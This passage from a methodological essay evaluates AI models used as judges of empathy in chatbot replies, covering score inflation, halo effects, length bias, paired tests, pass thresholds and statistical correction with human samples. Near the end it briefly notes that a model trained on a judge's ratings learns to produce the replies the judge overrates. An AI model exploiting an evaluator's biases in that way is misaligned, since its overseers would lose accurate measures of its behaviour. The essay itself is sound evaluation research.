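The paper's squared errors give a rough idea of how the judges did on single replies. For empathy, the average squared difference between Claude's score and the experts' was 1.18, which is too large to have been calculated from the nine averages. Claude's average inflation of 0.64 accounts for 0.64² = 0.41 of it. A perfect correction for that inflation would leave the other 0.77, whose square root is 0.88, so Claude's corrected score for a reply would typically still be almost a point away from the experts' score. The same calculation gives 0.85 to 0.90 for the other three judges.

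Some of that error is noise in the expert scores. The experts needed five to ten minutes per conversation and about 80 to 170 hours in total. That is enough time for one reading of each conversation, so many scores may come from a single expert. Even so, a consistency ICC of 0.91 does not reveal errors of this size. A developer who wants to use a judge on single replies should calculate its agreement on single replies, separately for each chatbot.

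### Repeatable scores can still be wrong

Developers often run a judge several times on the same text to see whether the score changes. That measures random variation in the judge, so a judge that gave every reply a 5 would pass.

Kiuchi and colleagues had 15 experts rate 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, then ran four recent models three times each on the same sessions. The ICC between runs was 0.84 to 0.93 for empathy. But all four models scored the sessions higher than the experts did, by 0.42 (Claude Opus 4.8), 0.62 (Claude Fable 5), 0.69 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 0.99 (GPT-5.5). GPT-5.5 gave 12 of the sessions exactly 4 for empathy in every run, while the experts' averages for those sessions were a little above 3.

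Giving the models more time to reason didn't reduce the inflation. GPT-5.5 inflated its empathy ratings by 0.87 at a lower reasoning setting and by 0.99 at the maximum. Claude Opus 4.8's inflation rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and Gemini's hardly changed.

The more serious error was in the scores for overall quality. In six of the sessions, GPT-4-turbo played the counsellor with a one-line instruction to be supportive. In another six, the same model followed a structured prompt that required two reflections of what the client had said before each new question. The experts clearly preferred the structured sessions, at 3.22 against 2.39. GPT-5.5 rated the one-line-prompt sessions higher, at 4.61 against 4.14, and so did Fable 5, at 4.44 against 3.97. Subtracting a constant from a judge's scores would not correct this error, because the two kinds of session would stay in the wrong order. On the narrower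 question about empathy, all four judges rated the structured sessions higher, as the experts did, which is another reason to avoid a single broad question.

In the reasons for their scores, the models often gave credit for respectful wording, orderly progress and quick movement towards a plan, in sessions where the experts complained about premature advice and shallow reflection of emotion. GPT-5.5 sometimes mentioned formulaic wording or limited emotional depth and still gave a high score. Reasons given by models aren't always accurate, but these fit the pattern in the scores.

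After the scoring, Kiuchi and colleagues asked the same models, in separate requests, to pick one counsellor response per session and improve it. In 52 of 72 cases, the models suggested a deeper reflection, which brings out an emotion or value that the client has only implied. So the models could identify a lack of deeper reflection as a weakness, even though it had lowered their scores too little. Asking for weaknesses before asking for a score might bring the scores closer to the experts', but a developer would have to test that, because written reasoning lowered agreement for some models in Kumar and colleagues' comparison.

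Eighteen sessions with simulated clients provide limited evidence, but repeatable scores still need to be checked against human ratings.

### One impression for seven questions

A judge may form one general impression and use it to answer every question in a rubric, so the separate answers may be no more informative than a single score. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and people are prone to it too.

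She and colleagues used seven questions, which covered general empathy, empathy for the specific emotion, understanding, consistency, fluency, harmlessness and sense of security. For o3-pro's dialogues, the AI judge's averages on all seven were between 4.97 and 5.00, while the crowdworkers' averages ranged from 3.87 for sense of security to 4.57 for fluency. The crowdworkers found the replies fluent but not especially reassuring, a difference that the judge's near-perfect scores don't show.

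The judge's scores were so uniform that they also didn't show which of the 100 dialogues were better. On three questions it gave every dialogue a 5, so its correlation with the crowdworkers' ratings can't be calculated. On the other four, the correlation was between −0.04 and 0.16. For the DeepSeek model's dialogues, where the judge used more of the scale, the correlations were 0.59 to 0.79. A judge can therefore rate one chatbot's dialogues fairly well and still be uninformative about a better chatbot's, even with the same rubric.

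Near-perfect scores are only indirect evidence of a halo, since a lenient judge could also give a 5 on each question separately. Kiuchi and colleagues asked AI judges about each quality in a separate request. Gemini gave the sessions with the one-line instruction 1.50 for partnership (how well the counsellor worked with the client as an equal) and 4.72 for overall quality. These scores are hard to reconcile with each other, but they show that AI judges don't always base every score on one impression.

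A developer can check for a halo effect by measuring how strongly the judge's scores on different questions correlate with each other, then comparing that with the same correlation in the human raters' scores. If warmth and understanding correlate at 0.5 in the human scores and 0.95 in the judge's, the judge is probably not rating them separately. The test needs some replies that are good in one respect and bad in another, such as a cold but accurate summary of the person's problem. If every reply is either good at everything or bad at everything, even a careful judge's scores will correlate strongly.

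### The judge's own writing, length and stock phrases

Language models may give higher scores to text they wrote themselves, which researchers call self-preference. That matters when a company uses its own model to compare its chatbot with a competitor's.

In *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 each wrote 156 short speeches in which a doctor tells a patient about a diagnosis. Both models then scored the speeches from 1 to 3 on affective empathy (sharing and validating the patient's emotion) and cognitive empathy (understanding the patient's perspective). GPT-4o scored its own speeches about a third of a point higher than Claude's for affective empathy, while Claude scored its own below GPT-4o's.

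Yao and colleagues interpret this as GPT-4o overrating itself and Claude underrating itself. But both judges preferred GPT-4o's speeches, and they would also have done so if those speeches were simply warmer. Four human raters scored 40 of GPT-4o's speeches lower than GPT-4o did, and about the same as Claude did. GPT-4o's scores were therefore too high by the raters' standard, but that may have had nothing to do with who wrote the speeches. The raters didn't score any of Claude's speeches, and GPT-4o scored affective empathy about 0.3 higher than Claude did, whoever had written the speech.

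A test for self-preference needs human scores for both the judge's own replies and another model's. Suppose people give model A's replies 2.4 on average and model B's 2.2, while model A as judge gives them 2.9 and 2.4. Model A overrates its own replies by 0.5 points and B's by 0.2, so it favors its own by 0.3. Without the human scores, nobody could tell how much of the 0.5-point gap between the judge's two averages was deserved. To test whether style is the cause, the developer can also have model A paraphrase some human-written replies without changing what they say, then check whether the judge's scores rise.

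Studies usually don't let a judge score its own replies, but it may still score those of a closely related model. In MentalAlign-70k, the published averages imply that GPT-4o still scored replies from GPT-4o mini. Contreras was stricter and never let a judge score a model from the same company.

AI judges from different companies may still share preferences that people don't. Contreras also asked the 25 models to describe their own behaviour. On responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), these self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings of the models' replies, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. The link with the judges' ratings remained after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks. The difference between the two correlations was only just significant (p = 0.042), so the finding needs replicating. If it holds up, three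 AI judges could agree with one another and all be wrong in the same way, which only a comparison with people's ratings would reveal.

Length is easier to check because words can be counted. When Contreras's AI judges rated how wordy the models were, their scores correlated at 0.87 with the average number of words per reply. People's ratings correlated with that average at only 0.44, perhaps because a long answer doesn't feel wordy if the user needs all of it. On responsiveness, which is closer to empathy, the judges' scores for single replies were almost unrelated to length or formatting (0.16 at most). A judge can therefore rely on length for one question and not for another.

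To check whether an AI judge is biased toward longer replies, the developer should subtract the human score from the judge's score for each reply and see whether the difference grows with word count. A correlation between the judge's score and length doesn't prove bias, because a longer reply may show more understanding.

Stock phrases and a polished manner are harder to measure. She and colleagues found that o3-pro had been polite, positive and constructive in the dialogues on which their judge and the crowdworkers disagreed most. In one, it pointed out the patient's mistake and added that it wasn't too late to put it right. The judge's explanations of its scores emphasised formality, accuracy and suitable advice, whereas the crowdworkers seemed to look for someone who acknowledged the patient's frustration without trying to fix it. Kiuchi and colleagues' judges gave similar reasons for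 their scores. Both studies used Japanese dialogues, in which polite forms may matter more than in English, so the error may differ in other languages.

### Different patients

Overall agreement is a poor measure of a judge's accuracy for small groups of users. Suppose a judge accurately scores replies to 95% of users but scores replies to the other 5% a full point too high. Its scores would be 0.05 points too high on average, which most developers would ignore.

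The patients in Yao and colleagues' study differed in age, sex, education, diagnosis and region of origin. To compare two AI judges with human raters, four members of the research team scored GPT-4o's speeches to patients without higher education, ten for each of four groups. They rated the speeches to African women lower in affective empathy than those to European women (p = 0.029). The AI judges' scores differed in the same direction, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A company using either judge to check whether its chatbot treats patients equally would have found no clear problem.

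This evidence is thin because it comes from one of several comparisons, with only 20 speeches, a three-point scale, and raters who knew each patient's background and were studying bias. The result is a reason to run the check in a larger study, but it doesn't establish that AI judges overlook unequal treatment.

The two judges also disagreed about whether warmth varied with the listener's age. GPT-4o scored speeches to children and older adults at roughly 2.8 to 3.0 for warmth, and speeches to the middle-aged at 2.1 to 2.6. Claude's scores for the same speeches showed no reliable difference. A company could therefore reach different conclusions about its chatbot depending on which judge it used.

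Both judges rated speeches about heart disease lower on affective empathy than speeches about Alzheimer's disease, by up to nearly a point. Because the models wrote a new speech for each patient, the judges might be biased or the heart disease speeches might actually be colder. Isolating the judges' bias requires keeping the speech the same and changing only the description of the patient.

### Paired tests

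A developer can test for most of the errors above by changing one thing about a reply and having the judge score both versions separately. Since everything else is identical, any consistent difference in score comes from the change.

For example, someone might write, "I didn't get the promotion. My manager told me in front of the whole team, and I had to sit through the rest of the meeting." The original reply is "Being told in front of everyone and then having to sit there sounds humiliating. What has work been like since?"

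| Change | New version | What a sound judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| Add a sympathetic phrase without content | "I'm so sorry you're going through this, and your feelings are valid. Being told in front of everyone and then having to sit there sounds humiliating. What has work been like since?" | Raise the score for warmth slightly at most, and leave the score for understanding alone |
| Keep the warmth but misstate the situation | "Finding out from a colleague after everyone else knew sounds humiliating. What has work been like since?" | Lower the score for understanding sharply |
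| Lengthen without adding anything | "Being told in front of everyone and then having to sit there sounds humiliating. It must have been embarrassing to hear it publicly and have to stay in the room. What has work been like since? How have things been there?" | Leave every score the same or lower it slightly |
| Replace understanding with agreement | "Your manager obviously wanted to embarrass you, and you deserved that promotion. What has work been like since?" | Lower the score for understanding, and raise any score for endorsement |
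| Change only the person | The message begins "I'm 28" in one copy and "I'm 58" in the other, with the original reply to both | Give both the same scores, unless human raters see a reason not to |

How the sympathetic phrase should be scored depends on the rubric. On EPITOME, saying sorry is a mild expression of concern, so a higher score for emotional reactions would be correct. Raising the interpretations score would be a mistake, because "your feelings are valid" fits any message.

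The misstated reply is probably the most useful of the five. It sounds as kind as the original, so a judge that mostly responds to tone will score both the same. A judge can only catch the error by comparing the reply with the message. The developer should include some subtle misstatements, such as calling the person angry when they only said they were tired, because almost any judge will notice a reply that mentions the wrong event.

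Trained raters need to confirm the expected result for the version that agrees with the person, because lay readers often miss endorsement. A rubric without a question about endorsement can still capture the loss of understanding. But if its only question is whether the person would feel validated, the score may rise because of a flaw in the rubric.

In the test of age and background, changing a detail about the person can change what a good reply would say. A 58-year-old may have lost their last chance of promotion, and a reply that ignores this could fairly get a lower score. Human raters should therefore score a sample of these pairs too, with each rater seeing only one version so that the purpose isn't obvious. If people give both versions the same score and the judge doesn't, the judge is responding to the person's age or background instead of the reply.

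Developers can write further pairs to test for other errors that concern them. For example, they could add "but everyone has bad days at work" to the original reply to see whether a judge notices a dismissive remark. The low agreement on dismissive replies in Kumar and colleagues' study leaves this uncertain. They could also present the same advice as a numbered plan to test for the preference for tidy structure that appeared in the Japanese counselling study.

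The original replies should be of middling quality. If the judge already gives the original a 5, the highest score, it will pass the test only because padding can't raise the score any further.

One pair is weak evidence, because scores vary from run to run and one situation may be unusual. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, then 50 pairs give the average difference to within about 0.22 of a point, and 200 pairs to within about 0.11. The developer should report the average difference for each type of change, along with the share of pairs in which the score moved the wrong way. For example, if padding raises half the scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point, the average difference is zero even though the judge got half the pairs wrong.

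## Deciding whether the AI judge may replace a human rater

Before seeing the data, the developer should decide what correlations, kappas and paired differences would be good enough to use the judge. Afterwards, it is easy to make a disappointing result pass, for instance by splitting the scale at a different point before calculating F1.

The team should write a plan that specifies the raters, the question, the statistic, the pass mark, the number of conversations, and what they will do if the judge fails. The plan should also specify whether the pass mark applies to the estimate or to the lower end of its confidence interval. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a judge tested on 50 conversations needs a kappa of about 0.82 for the lower end of its 95% interval to reach 0.70, while a judge tested on 200 needs about 0.76.

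### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a procedure for deciding, yes or no, whether an AI judge may replace a human rater. It compares the judge and each expert in turn with the remaining experts. Nobody had made that comparison for the previous sections, so they estimated how well a fourth expert would have agreed with three others. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 replies.

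1. Leave one rater out.
2. For each reply, measure how far the judge's score is from the remaining raters' scores, and how far the left-out rater's score is from them. On a numerical scale, this means squaring the differences, averaging them and taking the square root. For labels such as "dismissive", closeness is the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label.
3. Calculate the share of replies on which the judge was at least as close as the left-out rater, and the share on which the rater was at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both shares.
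4. Test whether the judge's share is reliably larger than the rater's share minus a margin. The margin is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers.
5. Repeat this for every rater and count the wins. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

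Because of the margin, a judge can "beat" a rater who was closer to the others slightly more often than it was.

### A worked example with three raters

Suppose raters A, B and C score a reply 3, 4 and 4, and the judge gives it 4. With A left out, the judge matches both remaining raters and A is a point away, so the judge is closer. With B or C left out, the remaining scores are 3 and 4, and the judge ties with the omitted rater because both gave a 4.

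The table shows invented results for 100 replies. The raters are experts, so the margin is 0.2.

| Rater left out | Judge closer | Tie | Rater closer | Judge's share | Rater's share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.60 | below 0.001 |
| B | 25 | 45 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.023 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

B's share is 0.05 higher than the judge's. To test this against the margin, each reply counts as 1 if B was closer, 0 for a tie and −1 if the judge was closer. These values have a standard deviation of 0.744, so the test statistic is

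(0.05 − 0.20) / (0.744 / √100) = −2.02

and the p-value is 0.023. C's lead is exactly as large as the margin, which gives no evidence that the judge is good enough.

Running three tests makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which sets stricter limits than the usual 0.05. With three raters, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.009 and the next at most 0.018. B's 0.023 is too high, so the judge beats only A and fails. Without the correction, it would beat both A and B and pass.

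If the proportions stayed the same over 200 replies, the p-value for B would fall to about 0.002 and the judge would pass. A judge can therefore fail because the sample was too small. But with the crowdworker margin of 0.1, the judge would fail even with 200 replies.

The choice of margin mattered just as much on real data. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models, the models passed on almost every dataset with margins above 0.3 and failed on almost every one with margins below 0.05. Anyone who picks the margin after seeing the results can therefore largely determine whether the judge passes. The suggested margins are also most lenient when the judge is compared with experts, whose time costs the most. That makes sense for a research project on a budget, but a service that screens replies to distressed people should base the margin on the harm a mistake could do. Calderon and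 colleagues accept this as a reason to choose a different value.

One of their ten datasets covers something close to empathy. In it, four experts assessed the emotional support that language models gave to queer youth. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each beat three of the four experts, while the other four models beat one or none. When the results were split by question, all six models passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the ten questions, which often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of the context. The pass rates are dated because these models are old. The variation between questions matches what Kumar and colleagues found and is a good reason to test each question separately.

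In the same data, whether a judge passes can depend on how many experts and replies are included. GPT-4o-mini beat a 0.75 share of raters on the full data, but an average share of only 0.10 on random subsets of three experts and 100 replies.

### What a pass can hide

The test compares the judge with the other raters, so an error they all make counts as the right answer. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test returns the raters' average score or the majority's label. In Chi and colleagues' study, lay majorities missed 12 of the 30 endorsing behaviours that both experts had marked. A judge tested against those lay raters would score best by missing the same 12.

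The test also counts how often the judge is further away than a rater, but not how much further. Suppose a judge ties with every rater on 95 of 100 replies. The other five are cruel, and the judge scores each of them 4 when every rater scored them 1. Each rater's lead is only 0.05, so the judge passes with a margin of 0.2 or even 0.1, despite missing every cruel reply the developer may have wanted it to catch.

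When most human scores are the same, a judge can also pass by giving that score most of the time. In one dataset, human raters gave 89% of summaries a 5 for consistency. A small Mistral model, which also gave mostly 5s, was at least as close as a randomly chosen rater 87% of the time, compared with around 45% for other models. Yet across all the questions in that dataset, Mistral's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores. A decent support chatbot will also get mostly high scores, so a generous judge could pass in the same way. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rare scores.

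Finally, an AI judge can look good because the human raters it is compared with are poor at the task. Anyone who reports that a judge passed should also report how well the raters agreed with one another and who they were.

### When the raters change from reply to reply

Crowdworkers often score only a few replies, so there may be no fixed panel from which to leave one person out. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to this situation. It draws at least three human ratings for each reply and replaces one at random with the judge's rating. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel with alpha for the mixed panel, and repeats the process on many random resamples of the replies to measure how much the difference varies.

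The margin depends on how much the human raters disagree. By default, disagreement (one minus alpha) may rise by a tenth when the AI replaces a human. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.50, the mixed panel has to stay above 0.45, and if the human panel has 0.90, the mixed panel has to stay above 0.89. The margin is smaller for larger panels, where one swapped rating has less effect on alpha.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 varied datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), or in 95 (47%) when each model used its best of five prompting methods. The second figure may be too high, because the best method may have done well partly by chance. Passing depended mainly on the task, so a judge's success on other tasks is weak evidence that it can rate empathy.

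They recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the raters share hardly any judgment for the AI to preserve. Some empathy data would not qualify. Chi and colleagues' lay raters had an ICC of 0.08 on endorsement, and Kiuchi and colleagues' experts were at 0.20 to 0.26 on most questions. ICC and alpha aren't identical, but with figures this low, the developer should fix the question or the raters before testing any judge.

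A judge can also pass the test even if it represents a minority of raters poorly, because the test draws ratings from the whole pool. When the opinions of particular groups matter, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group.

### Thresholds from essay scoring

Testing companies had to make this kind of decision long before language models could hold a conversation. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) set out guidelines at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items* (Liu, Brew and colleagues, 2014) and *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) confirm the main numbers.

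- The quadratic weighted kappa between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should fall short of the kappa between two humans by no more than 0.10.
- The machine's average should differ from the human average by no more than 0.15 standard deviations.

The 0.70 comes from squaring: 0.70² is 0.49, so about half the variation in the scores reflects something that machine and human share.

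The limits need to be applied together. The judge from the first section that scored every reply one point too high has a kappa of 0.71, so it would meet the first limit. But one point is 0.77 standard deviations of the human scores, five times what the third limit allows.

Williamson and colleagues' framework also covers the consequences for subgroups, since an overall average can hide errors that affect only some groups. *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* (Madnani, Loukina and colleagues, 2017) describes software that calculates the agreement statistics and the difference in averages separately for each group. Madnani and colleagues treat a gap between groups as a reason to investigate, since it may have a legitimate cause.

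A developer should set a limit for each group in advance, at least as strict as the overall one, and collect enough ratings to check it. If the differences between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, estimating a group's inflation to within 0.10 of a point takes about 250 replies from that group. With ten replies per group, as in Yao and colleagues' comparison of patients, the estimate would be uncertain by about half a point either way.

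### Three empathy results against the thresholds

On Encouraging Elaboration, Kumar and colleagues' AI judge had a kappa of 0.86 with the expert median, while pairs of experts had 0.62 to 0.73. The judge passes both limits on agreement, and even the lower end of its interval, about 0.76, is above 0.70. The difference in averages still needs a separate check, because a kappa of 0.86 is possible even when the averages differ by up to 0.57 standard deviations.

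On Dismissing Emotions, the same judge had a kappa of 0.17, while the experts' kappas ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. The judge fails the first limit by a wide margin and the second by at least 0.08.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's empathy scores in MentalAlign-70k fail on the average. Claude scored the replies 0.64 too high, and the experts' average was 4.05. Scores between 1 and 5 with that average can't have a standard deviation above

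√((5 − 4.05) × (4.05 − 1)) = 1.70

which would require every score to be a 1 or a 5. Claude's inflation is therefore at least 0.64/1.70 = 0.38 standard deviations, more than twice the limit, and with a realistic spread it would be larger still. The other three judges in that study fail too.

### Whether essay thresholds suit empathy

Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for high-stakes tests in which automated scoring complements human scoring. An AI judge of empathy usually works alone, so a service that relies on it to protect vulnerable users may need stricter limits. The guidelines may be stricter than necessary for an exploratory comparison of two prompts. Liu and colleagues call the choice of kappa thresholds "rather arbitrary" and used looser ones for their low-stakes science questions.

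The minimum of 0.70 is also reasonable only if human raters can reach it with each other. Liu and colleagues' raters typically scored about a tenth of the answers together until they reached a kappa of 0.90. But Kumar and colleagues' experts had a median kappa of 0.58, so most pairs would have failed as replacements for each other. Their AI judge would also fail on Validating Emotions, with a kappa of 0.63, even though no pair of experts exceeded 0.58 there.

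The minimum should not be lowered to whatever agreement the experts reach, because the limit on how far the judge may fall below human agreement gets easier to meet as the experts agree less. If two experts agree at 0.25, a judge at 0.16 meets that limit while barely agreeing with either. It is better to train the raters and average more of them, then keep the 0.70 minimum for the judge's agreement with their average. For the second limit, human agreement should be measured as one expert's agreement with the average of the others, so that it is comparable with the judge's.

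The limit on averages depends on how much human scores vary across the replies. It is 0.15 points when the scores have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.06 points when a chatbot's replies are so alike that the standard deviation is 0.4. Hardly anyone would notice a difference of 0.06 points on a five-point scale. For empathy, a limit set in points is easier to justify because the developer can explain what a tenth of a point would change.

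Casabianca and colleagues (2023) recommend another statistic, the proportional reduction in mean squared error. It measures how much better the machine predicts the human score than someone who gives every answer the average. For the four replies scored 1, 2, 3 and 4, always answering 2.5 gives an average squared error of 1.25. The generous judge's is 1, so it reduces the error by only

1 − 1/1.25 = 20%

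In practice, the target is the average score that many raters would give, so noise in individual human ratings doesn't count against the machine. That would help with empathy, where the noise is large, though some replies need more than one rating. There is no accepted pass mark yet, but the statistic can reveal problems in ratings that meet the older limits. Casabianca and colleagues found one test question with a kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in averages, but a reduction in error of only 25%.

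### Evidence beyond agreement

A judge could meet every limit so far and still measure something other than empathy. Test designers call the quality they want to measure the construct, and they call the evidence that scores reflect it construct validity. Scores can be wrong because they depend on something irrelevant, such as response length, or because they leave out part of the construct, as EPITOME leaves out harm.

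In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to GPT-4 as a scorer of test answers. Older scoring programs predicted human ratings from features that experts had designed to match the rubric, such as measures of grammar. A prompted language model has no such explicit connection to the rubric or the ratings, and its users often can't tell how it reached a score. Casabianca and colleagues conclude that it needs more evidence than the older programs did. Developers should document why they chose the model and the prompt, show how the rubric relates to the construct, check how scores on different questions relate to one another, and keep comparing the scores with human ratings after launch.

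Their main official source is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations published in 2014. The *Standards* mention automated scoring only three times and predate today's language models, but the basic requirement that evidence support each intended use of a score still applies.

For empathy, that evidence includes how closely the judge's scores track recipients' own ratings and, if a company claims that its chatbot helps people, how well the scores predict later outcomes. A strong link with outcomes is unlikely, since therapist empathy correlated with them at only 0.28 in Elliott and colleagues' analysis. If a judge correlates at 0.60 with human empathy ratings that predict outcomes this well, and measures nothing else that predicts outcomes, its scores would correlate with outcomes at about 0.60 × 0.28 = 0.17. A study would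 need around 275 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation.

The scores should also differ from scores for other things. Madnani and colleagues' software calculates how much of a correlation with human scores remains once the effect of length is removed, and a developer can do the same for an empathy judge. Suppose the judge correlates with people at 0.60 and with word count at 0.90, and people's scores correlate with word count at 0.60. The remaining correlation is

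(0.60 − 0.90 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.90²) × (1 − 0.60²)) = 0.17

so most of the apparent agreement came from preferring long replies.

Human raters should score politeness and empathy separately, using a sample that includes some replies that are courteous but cold and others that are blunt but perceptive. If the judge's empathy scores follow the human politeness scores more closely than the human empathy scores, the judge is measuring politeness more than empathy.

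An AI judge must still agree with the chosen raters to replace them. A judge that predicted recovery without agreeing with them would be valuable, but it wouldn't replace them.

### Requirements for four uses

Ranking chatbots is the least demanding use, because only differences in how much the judge inflates their scores matter. If the judge scores one chatbot 0.5 too high and another 0.2 too high, it will reverse any real lead of less than 0.3 that the second one has. With 200 human-rated replies per chatbot and the same standard deviation of 0.8 as before, a developer can estimate the difference in inflation to within about 0.16, so smaller gaps between chatbots shouldn't decide the ranking. If the judge compares replies in pairs, the developer should randomise their order, since AI judges may favour the first one, as Li and colleagues point out.

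Reporting an absolute score, such as "our chatbot averages 4.2", requires the AI judge's average to be accurate. None of the four judges in MentalAlign-70k could support such a claim unless its scores were corrected.

Flagging single conversations is harder because errors no longer average out and the important cases are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 replies are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It produces 180 correct flags and 490 false ones, so 73% of its flags are wrong. That may be acceptable if a person reviews each flag, but not if the system automatically blocks the reply. The 90% catch rate also needs to be estimated from enough harmful replies. If a judge caught 55 of 61, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 80% to 95%.

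An AI judge must meet the highest standard when its ratings are used as a reward in training. Training changes the model's replies, so the judge has to be right about text that didn't exist when the developer tested it. Training also leads the model to produce more of any replies that the judge overrates.

The pass marks in the table are suggested starting points. A developer should adjust them to how serious a mistake would be before collecting any data.

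| Use | What the judge has to get right | Evidence to collect | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Differences between the systems' averages | About 200 human-rated replies per system, including systems of similar quality | Same order as the human ratings wherever those show a reliable difference; no ranking on gaps smaller than the possible difference in inflation |
| Reporting an absolute level | The average score, overall and for each group of users | A random sample from ordinary use, with about 250 replies per group | Inflation within 0.15 human standard deviations overall and in every group, including the ends of the interval |
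| Flagging single conversations | Each conversation, especially the rare harmful ones | Several trained raters per conversation, extra harmful cases, and a random sample of the rest | A pass on the Alternative Annotator Test for that question; at least 80% of harmful replies caught at the lower end of the interval; a false-alarm rate that the reviewers can handle |
| Supplying a reward | Which of several replies to the same message is better, including kinds of reply that training has yet to produce | Agreement on single replies, paired tests, recipients' ratings, and new human ratings of the trained model's replies | At least 0.70 with a reliable human average on single replies; no reliable gain from padding, stock sympathy or endorsement; human scores that keep rising along with the judge's |

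## Correcting AI scores with a small human sample and checking them again later

An AI judge that scores replies too high can still help measure how good they are on average. The judge scores every reply, people score a random sample of the same replies, and the developer corrects the judge's average by the average difference between the two sets of scores on that sample. This works however much the judge inflates its scores, so the judge doesn't have to pass the tests in the previous section, though a weak judge saves less human work.

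### The corrected average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach for predictions from any machine-learning system, building on an older method from survey statistics. Their estimate of an average is

judge's average on the replies that only it scored − average of (judge's score − human score) on the replies that people also scored

The 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate by

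1.96 × √(variance of the differences / number of human-scored replies + variance of the judge's scores / number of other replies)

With thousands of other replies, the second part almost disappears, and the width depends on how much the differences vary. If a judge scored every reply exactly 0.8 too high, a few human ratings would be enough to measure the error.

The method requires no assumption about how the judge works. But people must score a sample of replies that nobody used to tune the judge's prompt. If the sample isn't random, the developer must reweight it.

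GPT-4o's empathy scores in MentalAlign-70k, the dataset with the inflated averages, provide a worked example. Badawi and colleagues report an average of 4.78 from GPT-4o, inflation of 0.82 and a mean squared error of 1.39. Removing the inflation from the squared error leaves the variance of the differences:

1.39 − 0.82² = 0.72

The standard deviation is therefore about 0.85. If experts had scored only 200 of the roughly 9,000 replies and found the same inflation, the corrected average would be 4.78 − 0.82 = 3.96, with a margin of error of 1.96 × 0.85/√200 ≈ 0.12.

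Using GPT-4o's thousands of scores reduced the number of expert ratings needed by only about 60. The experts' scores had a standard deviation of 0.975, so 200 expert ratings alone would have given the average to within 0.14. Getting to within 0.12 without the judge would have taken about 260.

### When the judge saves human effort

The number of ordinary ratings each human rating is worth equals the variance of the human scores divided by the variance of the differences between human and AI scores. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 1.1 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, each human rating is worth (1.1/0.5)² = 4.84 ordinary ratings. If the two standard deviations are equal, using the AI judge doesn't reduce the number of human ratings needed.

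The correction can even make the estimate less precise than using the human ratings alone. Suppose human and judge scores both have a standard deviation of 1 but correlate at only 0.3. The differences between them then have a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.4, compared with 1 for the human scores, so 200 human ratings with the correction give about the same precision as 143 without it.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight:

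human average in the sample + weight × (judge's average on the other replies − judge's average in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The method chooses the weight from the data, so a poor judge has little influence. When the judge has scored a very large batch, the reduction in human ratings needed depends only on how well its scores correlate with human ratings of individual replies.

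| Correlation on single replies | Work done by each human rating | Human ratings needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 190 |

Judging from the standard deviations in MentalAlign-70k, GPT-4o correlated with the experts at only about 0.50 on single replies, even though its consistency ICC across chatbots was 0.84. At that correlation, the weight would hardly have improved the worked example. A judge needs a correlation of about 0.7 to halve the human work, and few empathy results so far are clearly above that.

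To correct an average, it is better to collect one human rating for each of many replies than several ratings for each of a few. Suppose 0.40 of the 0.72 variance comes from the judge's real errors and 0.32 from noise in single human ratings. Spreading 200 ratings over 200 replies gives the average to within 0.12. Having five people rate each of 40 replies gives it only to within 0.21, because fewer replies mean a less precise estimate of the judge's average error. Testing the judge on single replies still requires several raters per reply. In either case, the ratings should come from many people, because if one lenient person does most of the rating, that leniency doesn't average out.

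Subtracting one number also wastes information when the judge's errors depend on its score. Human raters might give an average of 4.2 to the replies that the judge scores 5, but only 2.9 to those it scores 4. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recommends estimating the average human score for each judge score, applying those averages to the whole batch, and then correcting any remaining error with the human sample. In the paper's simulations, this gave narrower intervals than a single weight when the relationship between judge and human scores wasn't linear. The method needs enough human ratings at each judge score, which may be hard to get if the judge gives nearly everything a 5.

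### Yes-or-no ratings

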